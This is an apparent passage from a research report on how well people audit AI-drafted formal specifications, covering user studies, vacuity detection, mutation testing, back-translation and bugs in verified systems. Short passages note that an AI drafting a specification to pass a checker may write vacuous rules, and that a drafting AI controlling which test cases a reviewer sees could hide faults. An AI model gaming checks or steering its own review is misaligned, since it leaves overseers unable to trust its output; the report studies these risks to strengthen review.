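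Even neutral questions may make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each scenario came with three firm requirements. Each person saw three AI recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. For the smart lock, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend one that matched their answer but would arrive after the installation deadline.

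| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Mean time spent reviewing, in seconds | 81 | 55 |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations by similar amounts, so people became hardly better at telling them apart. Those who had answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check.

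Participants accepted 60% of recommendations whose fault lay in a part they had been asked about, and 43% of those whose fault lay elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues can't say how much of this difference comes from the asking, because the parts participants were asked about also followed their stated preferences, while the other part followed a random one.

These people weren't reviewing a formal specification and had nothing at stake. But if the effect carries over, a pharmacist who has just answered a question about excursions may skim the clause on excursions. The system can track which clauses came from its questions, so it could check those more thoroughly, and someone other than the pharmacist could audit them.

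### Stakeholders who disagree

In the example so far, one pharmacist has made every decision. But a finance manager may want a cheaper store, and the parents of the children it serves may want no risk. A distinguishing case still helps by showing people exactly where they differ, but it doesn't determine whose answer counts. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration* gives a designated person or process the authority to decide, and has the system keep the original request, the alternatives and the name of whoever chose.

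ARIA set aside £3.4m in October 2024 for research on the social side of Safeguarded AI and has funded six teams from it. One team, at the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on deliberation, in which members of the public discuss a specification before settling on it. Another, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. The Warwick project produced *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent.

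*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) matches existing voting methods to parts of the problem. For a numerical threshold, it suggests procedures based on the median. Suppose five people would let the air exceed 8 °C for at most 0, 5, 10, 30 and 120 minutes, respectively. The median is 10 minutes and the mean is 33. If the most lenient person exaggerates and says 600, the mean rises to 129 minutes but the median stays at 10.

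Taking the median answer settles a conflict of preferences but not a question of fact. If the person who said 0 is the only one who knows that the vaccine spoils at 9 °C, the others need to hear that before anyone votes.

The group also has to decide what to measure, for example air temperature, vaccine temperature, wasted doses or electricity. Multi-winner voting, which elects a fixed number of candidates, can pick a short list of measures that fairly represents different groups. Choosing the measures and their thresholds together is an open problem.

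Even with only two thresholds, taking the median of each separately can produce a combination that most people would reject. Suppose three people each propose a longest excursion and a highest temperature: 60 minutes and 15 °C, 60 minutes and 9 °C, and 5 minutes and 15 °C. The medians are 60 minutes and 15 °C, which the second person would reject as too warm and the third as too long.

ARIA also asked for bargaining methods for people whose goals can't be reconciled. John Nash's 1950 method picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose one store design gives the clinic a gain of 9 and the finance manager 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first has the larger total (10 versus 9), but Nash's method picks the second because its product is larger (20 versus 9). The method requires numbers for how much each side gains, and both sides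 have a reason to misstate them.

ARIA's call suggests eliciting acceptable risk as societal risk curves, which regulators already use for nuclear energy and aviation. A curve sets how often accidents may kill N or more people, for each N. It might allow an accident with at least ten deaths once in a thousand years, and one with at least a hundred deaths once in a hundred thousand years. Each point on the curve becomes a clause in the specification that limits the probability of such accidents, and a certificate has to show that the system stays below that limit. In this example, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer, so one large accident counts as worse than ten small ones with the same total deaths. People would have to agree on that weighting before anyone could prove that a system complies.

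## Experiments on how well people judge formal specifications

After the questions and the votes, someone still has to read the formula and judge whether it matches what people wanted. Many researchers assume that readers can do this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed a decade of papers on temporal logic and found 25 that described formal specifications as interpretable. None of the 25 had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors.

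### Judging the rules of a grid game

Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and some came from research groups in formal methods. The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home without meeting a red player. The red players never move. Participants saw a map and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how blue could move, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win.

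A made-up rule shows why this is hard. Suppose blue starts at home and has to obey

F[0,30](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home).

Blue satisfies the second half of the rule before it moves, so it can obey the whole rule by walking to the flag and staying there, which doesn't win the game. A reader who assumes Blue will play sensibly will imagine it bringing the flag home and approve the rule.

Participants chose between three answers: the specification guarantees a win, no plan can obey it, or some plan obeys it and loses. Each person judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60, half of them valid. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. That is better than the 33% expected from random guessing, but slightly worse than the roughly 50% expected from approving every specification.

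People were right significantly more often than wrong about valid specifications, but they erred more than half the time when a specification allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that readers stop once they find one winning plan, although the task requires them to rule out every losing one.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, indented English and decision trees, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Participants still preferred the English. Longer specifications weren't significantly harder, but all were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

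Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). If an organisation asked its auditors how sure they were and sent only the doubtful cases to a second reader, it would probably miss most of the auditors' mistakes.

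### Making readers draw examples

Siu then joined a second team that tried to make readers more thorough. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested 55 people on a simpler game, in which one blue player has 30 steps to reach a goal without coming next to a red player. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

One group simply answered, while the other two first had to draw paths on the map. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification before approving it, or a losing path that obeyed it before rejecting it. For one of these two groups, software blocked any path that broke the specification.

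| | No drawing | Drawing, unchecked | Drawing, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time, in minutes | 20 | 36 | 40 |
| Gave up and left out of the results | 4 of 17 | 3 of 18 | 1 of 16 |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group scored above chance, but the differences between groups weren't significant. Excluding people who gave up may have hidden a small benefit from drawing, because more people gave up in the group that didn't draw, and they would probably have scored low.

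Drawing three good paths can even mislead people. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rejected it. They had understood the rules well enough to find three winning paths, and took that as a sign that all paths would win.

One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. An auditor of the cold store could similarly imagine a saboteur who has to obey the specification. If a rule limits only mean kinetic temperature, the saboteur would soon think of freezing the stock for an hour. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for such gaps for a living, including lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

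This experiment did not reproduce the lean towards approval, as whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The number of possible answers may account for part of the difference between the two experiments. Siu's participants could reject a faulty specification for the wrong reason and get no credit, which lowers accuracy on faulty specifications even without a bias towards approval.

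### A formula that researchers get wrong

Some mistakes come from single formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* grew out of a robotics talk whose introduction to temporal logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, gave short exercises to students on a logic course in three different years (90, 57 and 11 people) and to 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before. Most of the exercises were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. After an exploratory first round, these shares of the answers were wrong:

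| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People had to write their own answers, so they would have scored close to zero by guessing. They were better at reading specifications than at writing them, which is encouraging for a plan in which AI systems write the specifications and people read them.

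One exercise asked for a formula that says the red light is on at exactly one moment, not necessarily the first. It needs two more operators: X means "at the next moment", and "p U q" means that p holds until q does. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made the mistake in this answer:

F (red ∧ X G ¬red).

In words, at some moment red is on, and from the next moment it is off for good. That correctly describes what happens after the flash but leaves out what happens before it. A correct version is

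¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red),

which keeps red off until the flash.

| Red light over time | On exactly once? | Wrong formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, then off for good | yes | accepts | accepts |
| never on | no | rejects | rejects |
| always on | no | rejects | rejects |
| on, off, on, then off for good | no | accepts | rejects |

People who write the wrong formula seem to take F to mean the *first* moment when red is on, but in the logic it can be any such moment, including the last of several. An auditor who tried the first three histories would find nothing wrong, because the mistake shows up only in a history with two flashes.

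The most common writing error was leaving out "always" (G). Without the G, the cold store's two-hour rule becomes T < 0 → F≤120 (T ≥ 2), which applies only to the first minute. A store that starts at 5 °C and freezes an hour later would satisfy it.

Many people also misunderstood "until". In everyday English, "the door stays open until somebody shuts it" can be true of a door that nobody ever shuts, but in temporal logic it is true only if somebody eventually shuts it. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed this requirement. If an AI system put that line into a world model, it would be assuming that the staff always shut the door eventually, and many readers would approve the assumption without noticing it.

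Siu and colleagues also saw signs of the approval bias when they reanalysed the exercises in which people judged whether a formula was true of a given history. People found it harder to recognise when a history broke the formula than when it satisfied it.

Studies of Z, an older specification language based on set theory, had similar results. Siu and colleagues describe work from the 1990s in which Vinter and others tested computer scientists who had trained in Z. These readers didn't always reason logically about a specification, and when it mentioned familiar things, they relied on what they already knew about them. A pharmacist who knows cold stores well might therefore mistake a faulty rule for the sensible one it resembles. The computer scientists' years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

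Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, gave multiple-choice questions to 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols and 83% of those about a single "if … then". Accuracy fell to 66% when one "if … then" was nested inside another, and to 63% for operations that left some situations undefined. The last result is worrying for audits because much of an auditor's job is to notice what a specification leaves out.

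### Programmers and AI-written assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, July 2026) reports the experiment closest to auditing AI drafts. It tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged assertions, which are conditions that stop a program with an error if they are false. An older OpenAI model had written each assertion as a postcondition for a short function.

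The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. The incorrect assertions were too strict, meaning that each would reject at least one correct answer. Participants saw ten cases each. They read the function, its description and an assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function itself was. Half of the assertions were incorrect, so guessing or approving everything would score about 50%.

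| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rightly | 74% | 49% |
| Mean time when the judgement was right | 103 s | 123 s |
| Mean time when it was wrong | 108 s | 97 s |

Participants approved 51% of the incorrect assertions, about the rate expected from random guessing. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Programming experience, skill in Python and practice with assertions didn't predict accuracy.

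A reader with these rates would be a weak auditor. Suppose again that one draft in ten is wrong. Out of 100 drafts, the reader would accept about 72, of which 5 are wrong, and would dispute 23 correct ones. The error rate among accepted drafts would fall from 10% to 7%. A second, equally good reader would lower it to 5% if the two made their mistakes independently, but nearly everyone misses some faults.

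The function that lists the elements two lists have in common has a fault of this kind. Its description asks for a sorted list without repeats. With the variables renamed, the incorrect assertion is

`result == sorted([x for x in list1 if x in list2 and result.count(x) == 1])`

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps each x that is also in the second list and appears once in the result. It keeps both 1s and drops the 2, which leaves [1, 1]. This isn't equal to [1], so the assertion rejects the right answer.

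Only 10% of those who saw this assertion called it incorrect. It has a part for every phrase in the description: "sorted" for sorted, "x in list2" for common, and "count(x) == 1" for no repeats. But the count checks for repeats in the result, which has none, so it doesn't catch repeats in the first list. The two examples in the function's description don't reveal the error, because neither has a repeat in its first list.

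The correct assertion for the same function got 92% approval. It is essentially the weak specification from Lahiri's example, but it counts as correct here because it never rejects a right answer. Participants separately rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings rose only weakly with the share of bugs the assertion could detect (rank correlation 0.18). Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that people have an intuitive sense of completeness, but a correlation that low is little help in deciding whether to approve a particular draft.

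The experiment therefore provides evidence mainly about the less dangerous kind of error, assertions that are too strict. These usually stop a working program sooner or later, and somebody investigates. An assertion that is too weak can let a faulty program keep running without prompting anyone to investigate.

For a function that matches brackets, 82% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. About 14 people judged each assertion, so the percentages for individual functions are imprecise.

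#### Explanations in English

Some cases explained the assertion in English, and the explanation could be accurate, too strict, too weak or a mixture. Kaufman and colleagues preregistered a prediction that explanations would help. Explanations gave no significant benefit overall, and even accurate ones were no better than none.

Incomplete explanations did the most harm. Accuracy was 54% with them, against 63% with no explanation. That gap could be chance, but people did significantly worse with incomplete explanations than with accurate ones. They were also more confident than people who had no explanation (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). For the common-elements function, an incomplete explanation mentioned that the result was sorted and that its elements were in both lists, but not that each appeared once. This result should worry developers of AI assistants that summarise specifications,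 because summaries leave things out.

Kaufman and colleagues listened to ten more people think aloud about five of the functions. Many compared the assertion with the description piece by piece, and the faulty common-elements assertion looks correct when checked that way. People used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they called an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected the assertion and wanted to confirm it was wrong. They rarely looked for a failing example when an assertion seemed correct. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition.

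### Writing with AI help, and rating the result

People appear far more capable in studies where they write specifications with an AI system. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), seven master's students added contracts and proof hints to programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They succeeded on 86% of tasks with the AI tool and 42% without it, and took 6.2 minutes instead of 11.1. Success meant that the verifier accepted the program and its tests. The tests relied only on the contract, so a contract too weak to imply the expected results would fail. This is a reasonable check on the specification, but the verifier performed it, so a student who accepted the tool's output without reading it would have got the same mark.

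In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), Carreira, Silva and colleagues gave 14 master's students two Dafny problems each, one to solve with ChatGPT and one without. The average grade was 17.4 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.4 without. The paper also reports a gain of 5.04 points, which doesn't match these averages. On the problems where students had to write both the specification and the program, those using ChatGPT scored 2.9 points lower on the specification.

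Some of the students couldn't judge ChatGPT's answers. One scored zero working alone and 19 with ChatGPT, but still had little confidence in the answer. Another got a correct solution from ChatGPT, didn't recognise that it was correct, and told the model to change it.

AI help doesn't always raise scores either. Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* that ChatGPT didn't make undergraduates' specifications more correct in the B-method, another formal language. Students who trusted it less did better. Distrust may make people check more carefully, or stronger students may both trust ChatGPT less and write better specifications.

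Other researchers ask people for their opinion of a specification but don't test whether the opinion is right. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C to rate specifications from 1 to 5. The specifications covered 14 functions and came from four AI tools and a human-written reference. The students didn't know the source of each specification.

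| Source | Helps understanding | Captures what the program should do | Strength in separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 3.99 | 3.95 | the standard |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |

The last column gives each tool's average recall with GPT-5, measured against reference specifications for 50 files. Readers could tell poor specifications from decent ones, but they rated SpecGen's about the same as the references, although its recall on the 50 files was only 60%. SpecGen's specifications may have been closer to the references on the 14 functions readers saw, because Ma and colleagues chose functions for which every tool had produced a specification. Even so, high ratings are poor evidence that readers would notice a missing requirement.

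### Reviewers with training, time and tools

A professional audit would differ from these experiments in ways that should help, most clearly in the auditors' training. The researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested made fewer mistakes than the students, and people familiar with formal methods scored higher in Siu and colleagues' game. But the researchers still got more than a quarter of the writing exercises wrong. Training in formal methods also mostly teaches people to write specifications, and they may need separate practice in finding flaws in them.

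More time probably helps only if people spend it looking for failures. Hurley and colleagues' participants took up to twice as long when they had to draw paths, but did not do significantly better. The programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 26 seconds longer on average than those who missed it, which may mean that care helps, or just that locating a fault takes time. No participant in either experiment had an afternoon to study one specification or a colleague to discuss it with.

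Tools could make a much bigger difference. None of the readers had a solver that searches for a losing plan or an input that breaks an assertion. In the grid games, a solver could have replaced the reader, because the researchers had defined winning precisely in order to mark the answers. Real auditors have to supply that definition themselves from what they know and want, so the games left out the hardest part of an audit as well as the most useful tool. Showing people concrete cases looks promising, because TiCoder's users, who judged tests before choosing a program, did far better than people who saw only the programs.

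In a real audit, the stakes and the error rate would be different too. Participants lost a dollar or two for a mistake, while a pharmacist who approves a bad rule may ruin a clinic's vaccines. Half of the specifications in the grid-game experiment and half of the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were faulty, whereas an auditor might approve fifty good drafts in a row and come to expect the next one to be good. It's unclear how that expectation would interact with a bias towards approval.

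Kaufman and colleagues write that researchers know comparatively little about how well developers judge generated specifications. There is even less evidence about how well people judge world models. None of these experiments measured how often people notice a missing assumption, such as a door left out of the model. None asked trained reviewers to audit a complete AI-drafted specification with a solver available, or asked people to judge a specification of their own wishes.

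An experiment on these questions needn't be huge. If reviewers catch around 80% of planted errors, about 250 judgements of faulty specifications would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. Twenty-five reviewers could each audit ten faulty specifications, mixed with correct ones to measure false alarms. The experiment would need somewhat more judgements than this, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

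## Counterexamples, mutations and other aids to review

The readers in those experiments had to work out for themselves which behaviours a formula allows. Software can do much of that work and show the reviewer a concrete case to judge. For example, a pharmacist can reject a case that includes an hour at −12 °C without reading the formula that allows it.

### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

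Suppose the cold store has an alarm, and an AI system drafts the rule "after a sensor fault the alarm sounds within five minutes":

G (fault → F≤5 alarm).

The cold-store model contains no sensor faults, so the rule holds even if nobody has connected the alarm. Vacuity detection software can reveal this by replacing part of the rule to make the rule harder to satisfy, then running the model checker again. If the rule still holds, the replaced part made no difference, and the software flags it. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, formally defines a vacuous pass the same way, as one where some part of the formula doesn't affect the result.

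| Part replaced | New rule | What it means if the new rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| "The alarm sounds within five minutes" becomes "false" | There is never a fault | The model has no faults |
| "Fault" becomes "true" | At every moment, the alarm is at most five minutes away | The alarm keeps going off, fault or no fault |

If neither new rule holds, the solver can produce a history in which a fault occurs and the alarm follows. Researchers call this history an interesting witness, and it's worth showing to the reviewer. If the alarm in it stops after one minute while the sensor is still broken, a pharmacist may realise that the rule should have required more.

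In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an efficient method for detecting vacuous passes, followed by a longer account in 2001. In their experience, about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

A vacuous pass probably doesn't always indicate a problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites other studies reporting that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as one. Some definitions of vacuity also require slow algorithms, so a user can wait a long time for a warning that doesn't matter to them. The cold store's two-hour recovery rule passes vacuously, which could mean that the controller works well or that the model omits whatever causes real cold rooms to freeze. Telling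 which is true takes someone who has seen a cold room freeze, because the software can't distinguish the two.

Vacuity detection is particularly useful for AI-written drafts, because an AI that has to get its specification past a checker may write a rule that constrains nothing. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written TLA+, uses it to separate meaningful passes from trivial ones. But vacuity detection would not catch "within five hours" written in place of "within five minutes" if the model included faults and the alarm responded to them.

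### Small examples

Alloy is a specification language from Daniel Jackson's group at MIT in which users describe a system as sets of objects and relations between them. Its analyser can produce examples that a specification allows or forbids by searching every case up to a size limit called the scope, such as three people and three courses. Users rely on the small-scope hypothesis that most errors show up in some small example.

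Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, describe a typical error. The requirement is "only students can be enrolled in courses". Their students most often got it wrong by writing "no professor is enrolled in a course", because some assumed that nobody could be both. A single person enrolled in a single course is enough to test this:

| The enrolled person is | Requirement | Students' version |
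|---|---|---|
| a student only | accepts | accepts |
| a professor only | rejects | rejects |
| both | accepts | rejects |
| neither | rejects | accepts |

The students' version is too strict for people who are both and too weak for people who are neither. A reviewer who saw only the top two rows would approve it.

Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 to write such examples from the English requirements, before anyone had written a specification. The test covered 43 requirements from four small teaching models. When GPT-5 wrote three acceptable and three unacceptable examples for each requirement, 96% of the examples were valid. They then ran suites of these examples, in different sizes, on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted.

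| Examples of each kind | Wrong specifications that escaped, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 6.4% |

Even with five examples of each kind, GPT-5 caught every wrong specification for only 5 of the 35 requirements scored. A brute-force search showed that, for most requirements, two examples of each kind could have caught them all, with at most three objects of each type. This is good evidence for the small-scope hypothesis, at least for requirements about who is related to whom. Picking the right small examples is much harder without knowing the errors in advance.

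The detection rates also leave out every requirement for which GPT-5 wrote an invalid example. One of these was "a professor cannot teach colleagues". In the reference specification, colleagues are professors who teach a course together. Many students, and GPT-5 in all three runs, took the word to mean any other professor. All nine of GPT-5's unacceptable examples for this requirement were invalid. They would have made a correct specification look wrong and the students' misreading look right.

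Small examples are less reliable when a problem takes time to build up. If the cold store's upper threshold is 8 °C instead of 6 °C, the quickest violation starts at 6 °C and takes 14 minutes. A solver that searches only ten-minute histories will find no violation.

### Deliberate changes

In mutation, a reviewer deliberately makes a small change to the system or the specification and sees whether any check detects it.

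To test whether a specification is too weak, the software changes the system and repeats the proof. Disconnecting the cold store's alarm, for example, should break a rule. If every rule still holds, the software can report to the reviewer that the specification would allow a store whose alarm never sounds. A change that breaks no rule does not always point to an error. Raising the compressor's upper threshold from 6 to 7 °C breaks no rule because the air stays below 7.15 °C, and the pharmacist may find that acceptable.

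Changing the specification can expose rules that are too strict as well as too weak. The software creates an edited version, called a mutant, by imitating a common mistake such as adding or removing "always". A solver then looks for a history that one version accepts and the other rejects. For example, if an AI system has left "always" out of the two-hour recovery rule, the software can put it back. The solver might then return a history in which the store freezes after an hour and stays frozen all day. The draft accepts this history, but the mutant rejects it. A pharmacist will say that the history should be rejected, which reveals an error in the draft that many readers of the formula would miss.

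Some edits change the text but not the meaning, like swapping the two halves of "at least 2 and at most 8". Testers call these equivalent mutants and normally discard them, because no case can distinguish them from the original. A solver can often prove that an edit is equivalent before a reviewer sees it. The check must also rule out contracts that no program can meet, as with CLEVER's equivalence proofs. When Amster and colleagues rewrote Dafny contracts to serve as controls for AI judges, they did this by keeping a rewrite only if Dafny could not prove its postcondition false.

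Most of the evidence for mutation comes from automatic scoring of specifications, so how much it helps human reviewers is less clear.

### Drafts that agree

A reviewer can also ask for several drafts and look at where they differ, but drafts can agree because they share a mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A program has to return the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. A language model wrote 30 specifications, of which only five were correct. The largest group of equivalent specifications had eight members, and these allowed −1 for every list. A majority vote would therefore choose a specification that allows a program to return −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the right answer is 1.

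Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write in two unfamiliar languages:

1. The model writes ten ordinary specifications.
2. Software cuts them into fragments and builds two small languages from the pieces. Both can express all ten, but the same specification has a different structure in each.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. The software accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

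They compared this with voting and with a round trip, in which a model translates a specification into English and back, and a solver checks that the result matches the original. The table gives the share of accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs and rejected every faulty program, with some allowance for solver timeouts.

| Benchmark and model | Voting | Round trip | Two languages |
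|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 42% | 28% | 52% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 28% | 11% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 61% | 43% | 69% |

Agreement across the two languages is better evidence, but between a fifth and a half of the accepted specifications still failed. Using two languages only modestly reduced how often the model made the same mistake twice. When two HumanEval+ drafts were both wrong, they were equivalent 25% of the time if they were in the same language and 22% of the time if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 10% and 6%.

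The method also accepts a specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the harder LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepts one for 73% and 49%. But the model's initial drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so most of voting's extra acceptances must be wrong.

Disagreement between drafts may be more useful to a reviewer than agreement. One task is to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the task description doesn't specify the result when the word to rotate is empty. In one language, the result for an empty word was "no" in eight of ten drafts, and in the other it was "yes" in all ten. Each set looked settled on its own, and only comparing them revealed that someone had to decide how to handle an empty word.

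### Translation back into English

The round-trip check performs poorly because it never compares the formula with the requirement. If a model writes a wrong formula, describes it accurately and translates the description back, it gets the same wrong formula, and the check passes.

Amster and colleagues use a different form of back-translation, in which one model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares that description with the requirement. For a program that should remove the first item of a list, one contract wrongly required removing the last. The first model's description included "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected the mismatch.

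The translator has to work without seeing the requirement. When it could see the requirement, the share of faulty statements detected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, presumably because its descriptions drifted towards the requirement. Translating without seeing the requirement raised the average of the success rates on faithful and faulty statements by 4.2 to 6.0 points over a single model with the same guidance.

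Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. For Lean statements, false alarms fell from about 30% to 13%, but missed errors rose from 4% to 12%, which is a bad trade if errors are dangerous. With the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two-step method beat a single call by at most about a point. However, that judge also saw the formal statement, which had weakened the method in the main experiment.

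The planted errors were also often crude. 92% of the faulty Isabelle statements simply negated the correct one. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, Mathesis, that used mistakes a model had actually made in Lean. In Mathesis, back-translation scored 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms.

When a person judges the translation, the English wording can itself mislead them, as "until" does in the line about the open door. A safer translation would add that somebody eventually shuts the door.

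### What happened when people used such aids

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, built a review tool for AI-written Python that combines several of these ideas. It is meant for people who may not be able to program:

1. Fixed rules translate most of the code into structured English. A language model describes the remaining parts, such as calls to software libraries.
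2. A language model links each part of the original request to the matching lines of English, then highlights lines that may not fit.
3. The user answers a question about each highlighted line, and a model repairs the code.
4. A bounded model checker searches for inputs that break the properties the user has approved.

Unlike a free-form summary, a translation made by fixed rules can't leave out a line because it seems unimportant. The researchers found that 82% to 83% of the bugs in a sample of AI-written programs were visible in such a translation. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request hadn't specified something.

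The tool raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. But in nearly all of these experiments, a language model that could see the correct program played the user. This simulated user could answer the tool's questions and correct highlighted lines, but could not change anything else. The results therefore depend on what the tool highlighted, and a fault elsewhere was unlikely to be fixed.

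The main study with real users had eight participants, four with professional programming experience and four with little. Two participants used each of the four review tools on each of eight tasks, for 16 trials per tool. The new tool's success rate fell between its two rates with simulated users, and participants rated it best for finding problems. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. The tool also took noticeably longer on short tasks. With GPT-5.4, it asked about nine questions per ordinary programming task and 86 per finance task, which is a lot for anyone to answer, although more than half of the questions led to a change in the code.

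The other experiments with people suggest that the choice of cases matters a lot. TiCoder's users benefited from judging tests that researchers had picked, but Hurley and colleagues found no significant benefit from having people draw their own examples. People may be better at judging revealing cases than at thinking of them.

### Who should choose the cases

If reviewers can't be relied on to find revealing cases, a program has to choose them. The drafting AI could easily do this, but the cases it picks are poor evidence that its own draft is correct. Even an honest AI system that has misread a requirement will tend to pick cases that fit the misreading, as GPT-5 did with "colleagues".

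Suppose one draft in ten is wrong, and the drafting AI shows the reviewer three cases that all look fine. If it would have found three such cases for a wrong draft too, the chance that this draft is wrong is still 10%. If a solver instead picks cases that would expose a wrong draft 80% of the time, and the reviewer judges them correctly and finds no problem, the chance falls to about 2%, though the reviewer may feel no more reassured.

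But a solver must be given something to search for, such as a difference between two drafts. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to draft candidate specifications for real requirements, including some for ventilators, aircraft and robots. A model checker then found short histories on which the candidates disagreed, aiming to eliminate about half the candidates with each judgement of a history. No requirement needed more than 11 histories, compared with up to 93 for an earlier method. The judgements came from expert specifications, so the experiment measured how many were needed, not whether people would get them right.

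For 14% of the requirements, none of the first 1,000 drafts was acceptable, and the researchers had to add an expert's version to the list. The solver chooses cases by comparing alternatives, so its choice depends on the drafting AI if that AI wrote them all. Some alternatives should therefore come from another source, such as a different model or fixed mutation rules. A solver can also list every example up to a small scope without any alternatives to compare.

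The drafting AI can still suggest cases, because an unacceptable history that the specification allows shows a problem with the draft no matter who found it. But it shouldn't be able to remove cases from the list or set the limits of the search. Otherwise it could limit the search to ten-minute histories, and the reviewer wouldn't see the cold store overheat in the fourteenth minute.

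## Where errors were found in verified software and AI-written proofs

Records of real projects include errors that remained after a proof, and often an account of what people had read. They can't give a detection rate, because nobody plants errors in a real project.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and specifications, then tested the systems with lost packets, duplicated packets and disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

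| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi wiped its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

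They found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the search and looked for such bugs specifically.

Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the world. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. If the network delivered an old update twice, a client could read the reply to a message and then find the message gone. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model requires. They were right about the theorem, but they had chosen a protocol that doesn't guarantee this behavior.

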